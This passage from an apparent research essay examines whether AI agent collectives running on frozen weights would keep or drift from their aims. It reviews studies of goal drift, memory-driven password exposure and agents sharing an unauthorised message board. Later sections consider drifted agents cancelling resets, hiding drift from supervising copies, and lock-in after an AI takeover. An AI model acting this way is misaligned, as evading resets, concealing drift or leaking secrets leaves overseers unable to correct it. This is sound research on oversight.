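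This supports the prediction that groups amplify weak shared biases, and it suggests that the effect could be strong in an AI collective with thousands of copies. The effect also depends on the copies mixing freely. If the same 800 agents worked in a hundred sealed teams of eight, about half of the teams would settle on Dog. Conventions would then vary between teams, but not because of differences in the agents' weights.

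### Opinions, personalities and values

Opinions, unlike arbitrary names, come with arguments. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) assigned agents opposing views on a disputed policy and measured their stances with a fixed questionnaire. In the five models tested without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds.

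Discussion changed this more for some models than others. Agents running on GPT-4.1 stayed in two camps and those on Claude Sonnet 5 partly did, while the camps disappeared with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call the change "alignment drift", meaning that agents departed from their assigned views, not from what the model's developers wanted.

The loss of the two camps has at least two possible explanations. The agents may have moved towards the model's default opinion, or they may have compromised. Only the first would count as a pull from the weights. Varying the relative sizes of the camps would help to distinguish them. If nine agents in ten started in favour of the policy, a compromise would probably be close to their view, but the model's default opinion would not change.

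Talking to others can also change agents in ways unrelated to the topic. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) reports on agents that started as clones and took a ten-question personality test. In one scenario, their profiles moved by 1.68 on the study's scale when they interacted and by 0.76 when they had the same briefing but no interaction. A second scenario gave nearly the same figures. Identical weights therefore don't guarantee that copies will keep describing themselves the same way. But a personality test records self-description, and an agent that calls itself more outgoing may still make the same decisions.

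*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) comes closest to the question of values. It gave simulated people particular values and had them converse repeatedly. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% of them changed their values by a strict criterion and 0.8% by a lenient one. Yet the society as a whole had the wrong mix of values. Many of the people meant to be balanced between "survival" values, such as security, and "self-expression" values, such as tolerance, came across as more concerned with survival.

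The two results are compatible because the study measured change by comparing each character's values in the first two conversations with their values over the whole history. If the model pushed a character towards survival values as soon as the character began to speak, the baseline would already include that shift. The comparison also understates any later shift, because the whole history includes the first two conversations. The low rate of change therefore does not show that the weights left assigned values unaffected, since a quick initial shift followed by stability would produce the same figures.

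GPT-4o was playing roles in a conversation, with nothing at stake. The experiment can show that it portrays some values less faithfully than others, but agents that hold power and act on a value for years might behave differently.

### When success decides what spreads

In the experiments so far, which text spread depended on how models read and wrote it. Something can also spread because it benefits those who adopt it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 people using AI assistants. Each person chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish.

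Beforehand, the researchers had asked each model to write strategies for three games with each attitude and to turn them into computer code, which gave 9,216 strategies. In the public goods game, each player can put one unit into a common pot, which the game doubles and shares equally. A contributor gets back half of their unit in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Each player therefore does better by keeping their unit, even though everyone does better if all contribute than if none do. The other two games involved preventing a disaster and sharing a resource that can run out.

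After each set of games, every user compared their result with another random user's and might copy that person's model and attitude. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total for the group and 100% at the best.

| Game | Group size | Users with the collective attitude | Welfare |
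|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the selfish attitude took over in all three games, with poor results for everyone. In groups of four, the collective attitude stayed fairly common in the public goods and shared-resource games, though not in the disaster game. Willis and colleagues suggest that the collective attitude likely persisted because some groups this small consist entirely of collective users by chance, and others copy them if those groups do well enough.

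Selection in this simulation acted on the users' choices. No model's weights changed, and no model read another's text during the games. The users' copying was also only slightly biased towards success. They copied someone with an equal score half the time, and the largest possible difference in scores would have raised that only to 73%. Willis and colleagues found that the results depended on the strength of this bias, although larger groups did worse throughout.

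If we count the users and their assistants as one system, its aims changed a great deal while the weights stayed the same. Something similar could happen in an AI collective without human users if agents copied the instructions of whichever teams got the most computing power. The weights would still matter, because each model interprets "selfish" in its own way. When groups of 64 played the public goods game, 65% of users ended up with a selfish GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 8% for a selfish Claude. But payoffs can move a group towards selfishness even when its model has no leaning that way.

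### When the weights change too

Two studies from 2026 offer useful theory about chains of text but do not test frozen weights. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B each through ten generations. At each generation, they went back to the original model and trained it on 50,000 passages written by its predecessor. This is closer to human generations than to a frozen collective, because every model starts out the same and is then trained on the previous generation's output.

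Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. LLaMA chains that started from ordinary text scored 0.41, and chains that started from artificially regular text scored 0.52. After ten generations they scored 0.31 and 0.33, so the starting text hardly mattered by then. Discarding a random 30% of the passages each generation made no real difference, but keeping the 70% that best conveyed information to another model held the score at 0.48. Where a chain ends up can therefore depend on which texts the group keeps, as well as on its learners' bias.

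Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, makes the same distinction with much simpler models, which predict each word by counting what has followed the previous few. He refits them to the new text in every generation. A word that makes up a share *p* of the text will be missing from a new batch of *M* words with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>.

A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100,000 words. If each batch completely replaces the last, a missing word is permanently lost, even though nothing selected against it. Riis shows that the shared text becomes shallower when whatever is typical is published, but that publishing what meets some standard of quality can preserve its deeper structure.

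Frozen weights prevent this kind of permanent loss. If an idea disappears from every record a collective keeps, the next copy is still as likely to think of it as the first copy was in the same context. Values that training put into the weights, including harmful ones, can return whenever the records stop suppressing them.

### What a test of values would need

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists topics that researchers have studied with chains of language models, including the properties of texts, invented languages and the evolution of cooperation. Cooperation is the closest of these to values. The biases in the best-controlled experiments are mostly accidents of training, such as a preference for the letter M, and nobody designed them to resist pressure. A trained aim such as honesty might influence a chain much more strongly. It might also give way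 more easily, because an agent can benefit from making a false statement but not from favouring one letter over another.

The colour-word experiment suggests a way to test aims. Researchers could start some chains with records that favour honesty and others with records that favour useful lies, run both on the same frozen model, and see whether they converge. They would have to measure choices as well as wording. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gives the final text of its chains to human readers to find out how it affects their trust and judgement. A test of aims could give its final text to an agent with money to spend or a report to file.

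*ValueFlow* (2026) gives a method for tracing how a changed value spreads through a network. It treats each reply as a point, with arrows from the replies its writer had read, then alters the values at one point and measures the effect on later replies. This separates how easily each agent changes from how the pattern of who reads whom spreads the change. Two collectives with the same weights could differ a great deal in that pattern. One whose copies all read a central archive would behave more like Tanaka's group of 800, while one whose copies worked in closed project folders would behave more like a hundred groups of eight.

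## Do long-running agents with memory change their aims?

Moltbook is a website like Reddit where only AI agents post. Unlike the agents in laboratory chains, its members join forums by topic, vote on one another's posts and may stay for months. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a public archive of 3.1 million Moltbook posts, made by about 179,000 agents between 27 January and 6 May 2026. It examines whether the forums had developed their own writing styles and, if so, whether individual agents had changed or only the forums' membership had.

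### Forums that grew apart

Li and colleagues picked 42 forums, each with at least 50 agents, 500 posts and eight active weeks. Software turned every post into a list of 384 numbers, **e**, in such a way that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike the posts are. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and about 0 when the posts have nothing to do with each other. For each forum and week, the researchers averaged this over all pairs of the *n* posts,

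*C* = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> cos(**e**<sub>*i*</sub>, **e**<sub>*j*</sub>),

and then fitted a straight line to the 18 weekly averages. A rising line means that the forum's posts were becoming more alike.

Similarity between posts rose over time in 23 forums, and the rise was statistically significant in 12 of them after correcting for multiple tests. It fell significantly in eight. In a random mix of posts from all 42 forums, similarity fell slightly, so the site as a whole was becoming more varied while many of its smaller, specialised forums were becoming more uniform. Word use also became less similar between forums in 816 of the 861 possible pairs, significantly so in 443. One forum about infrastructure for agents moved from general technical language to the jargon of regulation.

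The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the timing of the posts mattered. They shuffled the dates of the posts within each forum, recalculated the trend, and repeated this 1,000 times. In 22 of the 42 forums, the real trend was steeper than all 1,000 shuffled ones. But shuffling spreads each week's posts evenly over the whole period and leaves the trend almost flat, so any real variation from week to week can produce a steeper trend than every shuffle. This happened in the forum for OpenClaw users, where the slope was tiny and not statistically significant in the ordinary test (*p* = 0.21). The permutation test is therefore good evidence that these forums' posts changed over time, but weaker evidence that the forums were steadily becoming uniform.

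### Did the agents change, or the membership?

Suppose half of a forum's 100 agents write formally and half casually. If 30 casual agents leave and 30 formal ones join, the share of formal writers rises from 50% to 80%, although no agent has changed how it writes.

To see whether something like this had happened on Moltbook, Li and colleagues repeated their calculation using only agents that had been active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. 31 forums had enough of these agents to analyse. If agents gradually pick up their neighbours' habits, the long-standing members should have converged most. But most of their trends were flat or falling, and they did not converge significantly in any of the forums that had converged as a whole. Smaller samples make significance harder to reach, but they don't explain why so many of the trends failed to rise.

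Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to posts in the forum they had joined (0.47 on average) than to those in another forum picked at random (0.34). Agents whose posts were typical of their forum also stayed longer, but only by about two days on average (3.69 weeks against 3.40). Li and colleagues conclude that forums became distinct mainly by attracting and keeping agents that already suited them.

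Li and colleagues also found that forums with a larger share of late arrivals converged less, although one might expect turnover to speed up convergence if convergence depends on it. They suggest that a stable core helps a forum settle on a style.

Another kind of adaptation would be hard for the study to detect, because a language model adjusts to its context at once. According to Li and colleagues, an agent writes each post from its standing instructions and the current thread, so a newcomer that has just read a thread about regulation may sound like a regulator in its first post. In the data, it would look the same as an agent that had suited the forum before joining. The agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers fitted, so the thread could explain much of the rest, as could the instructions, which the archive doesn't include.

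Li and colleagues believe that Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory of their own experiences. If so, slow adaptation was nearly impossible, and its absence is weak evidence about agents that keep records. But Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as storing its memory in plain text files that the agent reads and rewrites.

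Other studies of Moltbook differ on whether individual agents change. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no robust, lasting adaptation to the society. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that after a post won many upvotes, its writer posted more often and moved away from the persona in its profile. Both findings can be true, because an agent can depart from its persona without becoming more like its neighbours, for instance if it reverts to the model's usual manner.

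The same ambiguity applies to any claim that an AI collective's culture has drifted, since the cause could be adaptation or sorting. If agents adapt to one another, a collective could drift even if all its members began with the same notes and instructions. Sorting requires members that already differ, and it can only spread what some of them already favour. It would have little effect among copies of one model with similar instructions. It would have more if the copies had different roles, or if a rule assigned extra copies to whichever teams did best.

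### Holding a goal and inheriting a lapse

Forum posts show what agents write about, which is weak evidence of their aims. Tests of goal drift provide better evidence because they record what an agent does with money or patients. None of these tests changed the models' weights.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced the simulated fund manager that Menon and colleagues later used. The paper tested agents over more than 100,000 tokens of text, and all of them tended to drift more when the task was long and messages pushed them towards a rival goal.

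A year later, Menon and colleagues found that newer models had largely stopped doing this. They told each model to maximise profit, sent it messages in favour of cutting emissions, and ran the simulation ten times, for 30 steps each. All the models except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, kept to their goal with only small fluctuations.

Ten runs of 30 steps can't rule out slow drift, though. If an agent had one chance in 10,000 of abandoning its goal at each step, there would be a 97% chance that it kept its goal through all 300 steps. But it would be more likely than not to abandon its goal within 7,000 steps, which a busy institution might get through in days.

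The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had them manage the fund for the next ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were reliable when starting from scratch, continued in the wrong direction and usually drifted further. When allowed to reason before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly named the right goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

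Recovery matters a great deal to a group whose members inherit one another's records. As in the toy model of values A and B, such a group is off its goal for a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time in the long run, where *a* is now the chance that an agent drifts after reading a sound record and *b* the chance that it corrects a record that has drifted. With invented numbers:

| Chance of drifting (*a*) | Chance of correcting (*b*) | Time off the goal |
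|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

All three groups would do equally well in a short test that started from a clean record. A developer who ran only that test would learn something about *a* but nothing about *b*.

In another test by Menon and colleagues, each model worked from a record of its own actions. It pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to favour low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as if their past behaviour counted for more than the new instructions. The version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched. A record can therefore preserve an aim as well as change it, which helps if the recorded aim was a good one.

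Some of the apparent drift may have been confusion or poor execution. In one variant, models had to cut emissions first and return to profit later. Several put new money into profitable companies but never sold the green shares they already held. When clearer instructions told the models to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, GPT-5-mini's results went from imperfect to consistently perfect. Menon and colleagues also tested an emergency room task in which agents had to rank insured patients first, and found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

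In these experiments the researchers wrote the goal into the agent's context, so both the goal and the pressure against it were text. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also involves preferences from training. Its agents did multi-step programming tasks under an instructed constraint, which comments or other signals in their environment could push against. Agents broke some constraints far more readily than others. The paper names three likely causes: how well the constraint agrees with the model's values, how strong the pressure from the environment is, and how much context has built up. The first suggests that trained values influence a long-running agent even when its instructions conflict with them. Drift away from an instruction might then be a return to the values in the weights, so it is poor evidence that frozen weights bound aims loosely.

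### What piles up in memory

An agent's behaviour can also change because the world around it changes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on the mailbox of one employee of the energy company Enron as it approached collapse in 2001. The assistant broke more and more rules, for example by revealing private information, but so did a version with no memory, because the emails had become more sensitive.

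To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues took snapshots of the assistant's stored records at intervals and gave it the same 40 requests with each snapshot. Nobody had planted malicious content in the records. They compared the assistant's answers with those of the same model without memory, and counted a violation only if the memoryless version behaved safely and the unsafe content could have come from the stored records.

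Violations usually became more common as the assistant's memory filled with records from a medical practice or a university registry. They reached 30–50% of requests with memory systems that searched widely through the past, but mostly stayed at 10–20% with a system that kept to recent events. These rates are high because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the records left most of the increase in place, so their content mattered more than their order.

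One of their examples shows how a summary can do harm. An assistant read in two emails that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another would receive £25,000. It stored this as "£15K–£25K for European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised her £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

The researchers also tested agents that can run programs on a user's computer, including OpenClaw agents. They filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens of routine talk between developers, then assigned 20 ordinary tasks in which following a note from an earlier session could expose a password. In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposure became more common as memory grew, and no agent pointed out the problem. With GPT-5.4, exposure rose to two of the 20 tasks on OpenClaw and six of the 20 on a rival platform.

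Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Safety instructions may lose their influence as the text gets longer, and constant harmless talk about settings and services may make handling passwords seem normal. Nothing in the results suggests that the agents had come to favour exposing passwords. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* reports that neutral memories had little effect, but biased ones degraded the agents' choices even when they made up only a small part of what the agent retrieved. Harmless records may therefore be enough to make an agent careless, but a consistent bias in its choices requires biased records.

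Rewriting records also introduces errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that keep condensing their experience into general lessons. Each update rewrites the result of earlier ones, so small mistakes compound. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the same problems it had drawn its lessons from. On a series of puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 6.8 points higher when it could add notes but not rewrite old ones. It scored 26.8 points higher when it also couldn't see its earlier notes while writing new ones. The remedy is to keep the original in view, as it was for people copying drawings. These laboratory tests showed a loss of skill within single agents, but a charter that agents summarised afresh every month could presumably lose its exceptions in the same way.

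Much of the change that seems to come from talking to others could be an agent's response to its own accumulated text. In the clone experiment of *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, a control group wrote alone for the same 30 rounds. Writing alone produced about three-quarters of the extra movement in personality scores that conversation had produced, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

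Tallam urges similar caution about his finding that an agent's manner outlasted the edit that caused it. In a further comparison on two models, he restored the agents' self-description, but their wording still differed from the original about 98% as much as it had before. On GPT-4o-mini, however, the memories had added little to the change, raising his measure of difference from 0.774 to 0.829. He says the memories may have carried the change forward, or his way of measuring it may have produced the pattern.

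### When copies of Claude talk freely

Goals, tasks and stored records all restrict what an agent writes. Anthropic removed nearly all of these in an experiment described in its May 2025 system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other on any topic, for 30 turns at a time.

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank space that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation across 200 conversations. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

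Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a task or a role, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions reached the blissful state within 50 turns. Although the attractor was strong, a small change to the rules was enough to keep copies away from it. When they could end their conversation whenever they liked, they usually stopped after about seven turns, after discussing consciousness and thanking each other effusively but before moving on to spiritual language, emoji or silence.

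Anthropic repeated the experiment with later models, running 200 conversations for each, and reported the results in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of conversations for the two newest models in the card's table.

| Model | Frequent topic | Frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
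| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji back and forth, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

The blissful ending disappeared completely from the 4.5 generation onwards. Since each set of conversations started from similar short prompts, the differences between models must come largely from their weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that frozen weights can lead a group of copies to settle over time on a narrow range of topics characteristic of their model, and that those topics can surprise the people who trained it. Anthropic is unsure whether the differences amount to personalities or only to trained habits of style. The copies kept returning to the same topics, but they showed little sign of lasting purpose. Some began by inventing a small project to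 do together and dropped it within a few turns.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation shared an unauthorised message board in July 2026. This shows fast coordination through shared text, but it does not show a lasting change of values.

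### Operators and upgrades

The differences between generations of Claude make Moltbook an imperfect model of a frozen collective, because its agents' weights can change. The people who set up the agents choose which company's model each one runs on, and can rewrite its instructions or move it to a newer model at any time. If a forum's members all ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and their owners switched them to Claude Opus 4.6, talk of consciousness might largely vanish within a week. An observer who saw only the posts could think the culture had changed on its own, when the new weights had caused the change.

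Li and colleagues partly guarded against this by subtracting each week's average for all the forums, which removes the effect of an update that reaches everyone at once. After this subtraction, 32 of the 42 forums still had rising trends. But it can't remove the effect of an upgrade that changes one forum's members more than another's, and the archive doesn't record who changed an agent's instructions or when.

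The controlled studies avoid the operators and the mixture of models, but they are short, covering some 40 steps of trading, a few thousand office messages or 30 turns of conversation. Even Moltbook's archive covers only 100 days. The human changes being compared took decades, during which people made some sacrifices to act on their values. An agent that took up the jargon of regulation on the forum may have kept doing its owner's work exactly as before, and nobody has compared the posts of Moltbook's agents with what they did elsewhere.

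## Which other differences make the bound tighter or looser?

Even if weights worked just like a genome, an AI collective would drift differently from a human society. Its members start out identical, copy records exactly and can restart from a saved state. They have no children, never go hungry and can exchange messages far more often than people do. Some of these differences would keep the group's aims stable, and others would let them change further or faster.

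### Identical copies

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against slavery addressed to their fellow Quakers. Their yearly meeting didn't agree until 1776. Most human groups contain a few people with unusual convictions, and sometimes the majority comes to agree with them.

Copies of one model don't differ in temperament. A copy can still arrive at an unusual view after reading something unusual, but most other copies would probably react similarly to the same text. The collective therefore has fewer ways to start on a new value than an equally large group of people, which somewhat narrows the range of values it can reach.

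The effect on the long-run distribution is probably larger. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that a population may fail to keep even a very effective solution if it conflicts with the learners' biases. They suggest that people and machines together could maintain a wider variety of culture than either alone, because their biases differ. By the same reasoning, a society of copies should maintain less variety, since every member has the same biases.

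Identical members are also bad at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose nine agents vote on whether a town's water is safe, and each has a 10% chance of making a random error. The majority will be wrong only about once in 1,100 votes. But if training left a gap in the model's knowledge, such as the fact that nitrate harms infants more than adults, all nine agents will miss the problem and vote the same way. Similarly, an argument that changes one copy's aims could change those of every copy that reads it. So using identical copies slows random drift but lets a single cause affect every member.

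### Exact records

People lose information when they learn from one another, because they misunderstand what they see or hear. Writing reduced this loss. Brinkmann and colleagues expect machines to reduce it further, since a machine can both store a text and explain it to a learner.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes how long exact storage could last. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Its simplest storage method is to keep several copies of a record and trust the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage to a particular character, a majority of five copies will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. Regular repairs could then keep the record intact almost indefinitely. The method depends on the copies failing independently,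 so they should be kept in different places.

Exact storage doesn't completely remove the transmission bottleneck. An agent can read only what fits in its context, so something has to select or summarise the records. A text's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. The main author of the American Declaration of Independence owned slaves when he wrote in 1776 that "all men are created equal", and abolitionists later quoted the same words against slavery.

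A permanent record can also change where a culture settles. In the village with two norms about stray goats, the founders' influence fades without such a record, and learners who sample hold norm A, returning the goat, 60% of the time. If every learner also reads a note from the founders that counts as much in favour of A as seeing one goat returned, the odds on A before a learner sees any goats rise from 1.5 to 13.5. A then holds 93% of the time in the long run. If the note favours B instead, A holds only 14% of the time.

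A note that everyone reads works like an addition to the inborn bias, and the starting point has a lasting effect. This makes the weights less decisive, because two collectives with the same weights but different founding documents could settle permanently on different aims. Exact copying also preserves whatever is in the record, including a note that a later group of agents added after its aims had drifted.

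### No childhood, death, hunger or kin

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that change people's goals: bodily conditions such as starvation, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Bodily conditions and ageing would not affect agents on frozen weights, but arguments and pressure from other agents still could.

They would also have no childhood, so no generation of newcomers could fail to learn the group's values. That should slow change.

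The effect of death is harder to judge. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the replacement of dead leaders by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Removing death might therefore slow political change less than expected.

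The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Individual people also change their values within a lifetime. Software can last forever too, Hanson writes, but its values often change and it "consistently rots".

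His examples are weaker evidence about frozen weights than about immortality in general. A city replaces its citizens, and nobody can restart it with the citizens it had in 1700. Software usually rots because programmers alter it or the systems around it change, while an untouched file stays the same. A frozen model could still become outdated if the world around it changed so much that its old habits had new results.

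Hunger and kinship limit human values as well as changing them. People who stopped caring about food or children would soon suffer for it. An AI collective would also stop running if it neglected its power stations, but it could let every farm fail without any agent suffering. Its weights may include some concern for families, learned from human text, but agents have no children whose needs could renew that concern. In this respect, the collective could adopt a wider range of aims than a human society could.

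### More exchanges per year

Greater speed shortens the time a group takes to reach its long-run pattern of values, but it doesn't change which values the group can reach or how often it would hold them in the long run. In the goat village, learners who sampled and saw ten examples took about 480 generations to lose most of the founders' influence. At 25 years per generation, that is 12,000 years. If agents handed over to fresh copies every hour and each handover worked like a generation, the same change would take 20 days.

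Handovers between copies may not work like human generations, since a new copy can read the same founding documents as the first one. Drift that looks negligible in each exchange could still be large over a year.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson suggests measuring the drift of digital minds against the speed of everything else they do. Their economy might double every few months. He thinks we should accept their values changing about as far as ours would have without them, even if the change happens sooner. But people living under such a collective would experience the change in ordinary years, and might see as much moral change in one year as their ancestors saw in several centuries.

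### Restarting from the original

An AI collective that keeps the weights and the original instructions can ask an unaltered copy of its first members about a new problem, whereas a human society can only read what its founders wrote.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how a group could hold its values steady by using saved copies of whole brain emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. An emulation would learn and change like a person. But a government could test one saved state for loyalty and run many copies of it as police and officials. It could then replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before the copy had time to develop different loyalties.

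Frozen weights make resets much easier, because only the context has to be cleared. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of adopting a rival aim at each step and would never give it up unaided. If a reset clears everything every 100 steps, the agent will spend about 0.5% of its time pursuing the rival aim, compared with about 5% if resets come every 1,000 steps. Without resets, it will eventually adopt the rival aim and keep it.

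Some jobs don't allow an AI system to be completely reset. In a scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped to write, a system called Agent-0 needs long-term memory because it spends months at a time learning about new research topics. The memory also changes its values. Sometimes Agent-0 revises them on purpose after thinking about moral philosophy, and sometimes it notices that its attitude to something like democracy has changed and doesn't know why. At first the developers correct such changes by retraining it, which frozen weights would rule out.

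Finnveden and colleagues suggest using copies that have read much less to supervise agents that need a lot of context. These copies would check each new idea or design before anyone uses it, and could stop the agents from doing anything catastrophic. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, brief them in different ways and let them discuss the answer.

The fresh copies would have to distinguish drift from learning. One sign of drift is that a less-informed copy, given a short and accurate account of the new behaviour, is sure that the behaviour breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. For example, a fresh copy should accept a water collective's switch to disinfecting with ultraviolet light once it has seen the evidence, but object if the collective accepts unsafe water to save money. Another sign is that copies reach different conclusions when they are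 given the same arguments in a different order.

The account helps only if it is accurate. Agents whose aims had drifted might write it in a way that hid the drift, even if they didn't intend to deceive anyone.

### Hanson and the case for lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues use resets as part of a much larger claim. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument has three parts:

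1. An institution could store its values in great detail, including whole minds that can interpret them, and error correction could preserve them.
2. AI systems could share those values, and testing, supervision and resets could stop them from drifting.
3. If the institution already had unrivalled military and economic power, it could keep copies of everything in many places and prevent anyone else from overthrowing it.

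Finnveden and colleagues are least sure of the second part. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and follows its program correctly, but values can still change while the program runs correctly. Copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from small talk to cosmic unity, and this required no hardware failure. People seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AI systems do the same, any new experience might alter their values. Even so, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. As a last resort, it could ban certain lines of philosophy or halt technological progress.

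Hanson expects far less stability. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that AI systems made in our image would get their main norms and values from their culture, as we do. If they also inherit our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists, he sees no reason for their natural rate of drift to differ much from ours. By "drift" he mainly means movement away from values that help a culture survive, such as those that lead people to have enough children. The same movement would still count as value drift in the broader sense even if someone considered it moral progress.

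His premise about inheritance is plausible for a model trained on human writing, which contains plenty of both conservatism and protest. But he is writing about emulations and AI in general, and he doesn't discuss how frozen weights or routine resets would affect the rate.

His best reply to the case for lock-in is that it may be inefficient. *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) observes that shared values are common in small units and rare in large ones. For example, the parts of one brain have more in common than the members of a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. A copy that is best at the average task may also be much worse than a specialist at each particular task.

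Frozen weights weaken this objection somewhat, because two agents' notes can go into the same archive, whereas two specialised emulations might be impossible to merge. But a team that runs a port for ten years will depend on ten years of notes, and a supervisor could not easily separate the team's knowledge of ships from the aims it has developed.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible for an institution that wants it, and they explicitly don't argue that it is likely. Hanson describes what he expects when no such institution is in control. Finnveden and colleagues also leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, which is the situation considered here. Many of the methods they describe would still be available to agents that had seized power, but those agents would need to agree on what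 to preserve.

### When the drifted group controls the reset

A group has a reason to protect its present aims, because successors with other aims would probably do less to achieve them. Once its aims have changed, it has the same reason to protect the new ones. Few New Zealanders would now restore the all-male electorate of 1892 just because voters then preferred it. Agents whose aims had drifted might likewise feel no obligation to restart their founders from the original weights, even though those weights would still be on file.

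Suppose a collective resets itself completely every week. Each week, its aims have a 1% chance of drifting noticeably, and if they do, there is a 1% chance that the drifted agents cancel the reset for good. The weekly chance of losing the reset is therefore one in 10,000, and the collective would more likely than not lose it within about 130 years. To have a 90% chance of keeping the reset for a million years, it would have to reduce the weekly chance to about one in 500 million.

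Defenders of lock-in have two good answers. First, agents whose aims have drifted need not control the reset, because the institution can give that power to copies that read very little and check one another. A change would then have to affect most of these copies before any of them reported it. Second, the institution can improve its safeguards over time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it might at first invest only enough to stay stable for a few decades, and use that time to learn how to last longer. If the risk of failure were 1% a year in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the chance of ever failing would be about 18%.

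Identical copies make the first answer less reassuring, since an argument that persuades one guard might persuade all of them. Running the guards on different models would help, if the collective has more than one. The second answer requires the founders to begin this work before their aims have moved far, and agents that exchange messages every few seconds might not have much time.

### Competition between AI groups

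A collective's aims can change even if no agent changes its mind. For example, two groups of agents might run on the same weights but have different records. The first group's records include an instruction to spend part of its computing power looking after wild land, which nobody pays for. The second group's records contain nothing about wild land, so it puts all its computing power into paid work and grows 2% faster each week. If the second group starts with 1% of the collective's computing power, it will have half after about four and a half years and 99% after about nine. Concern for wild land will then have almost disappeared from the collective, although every member of the first group still has it.

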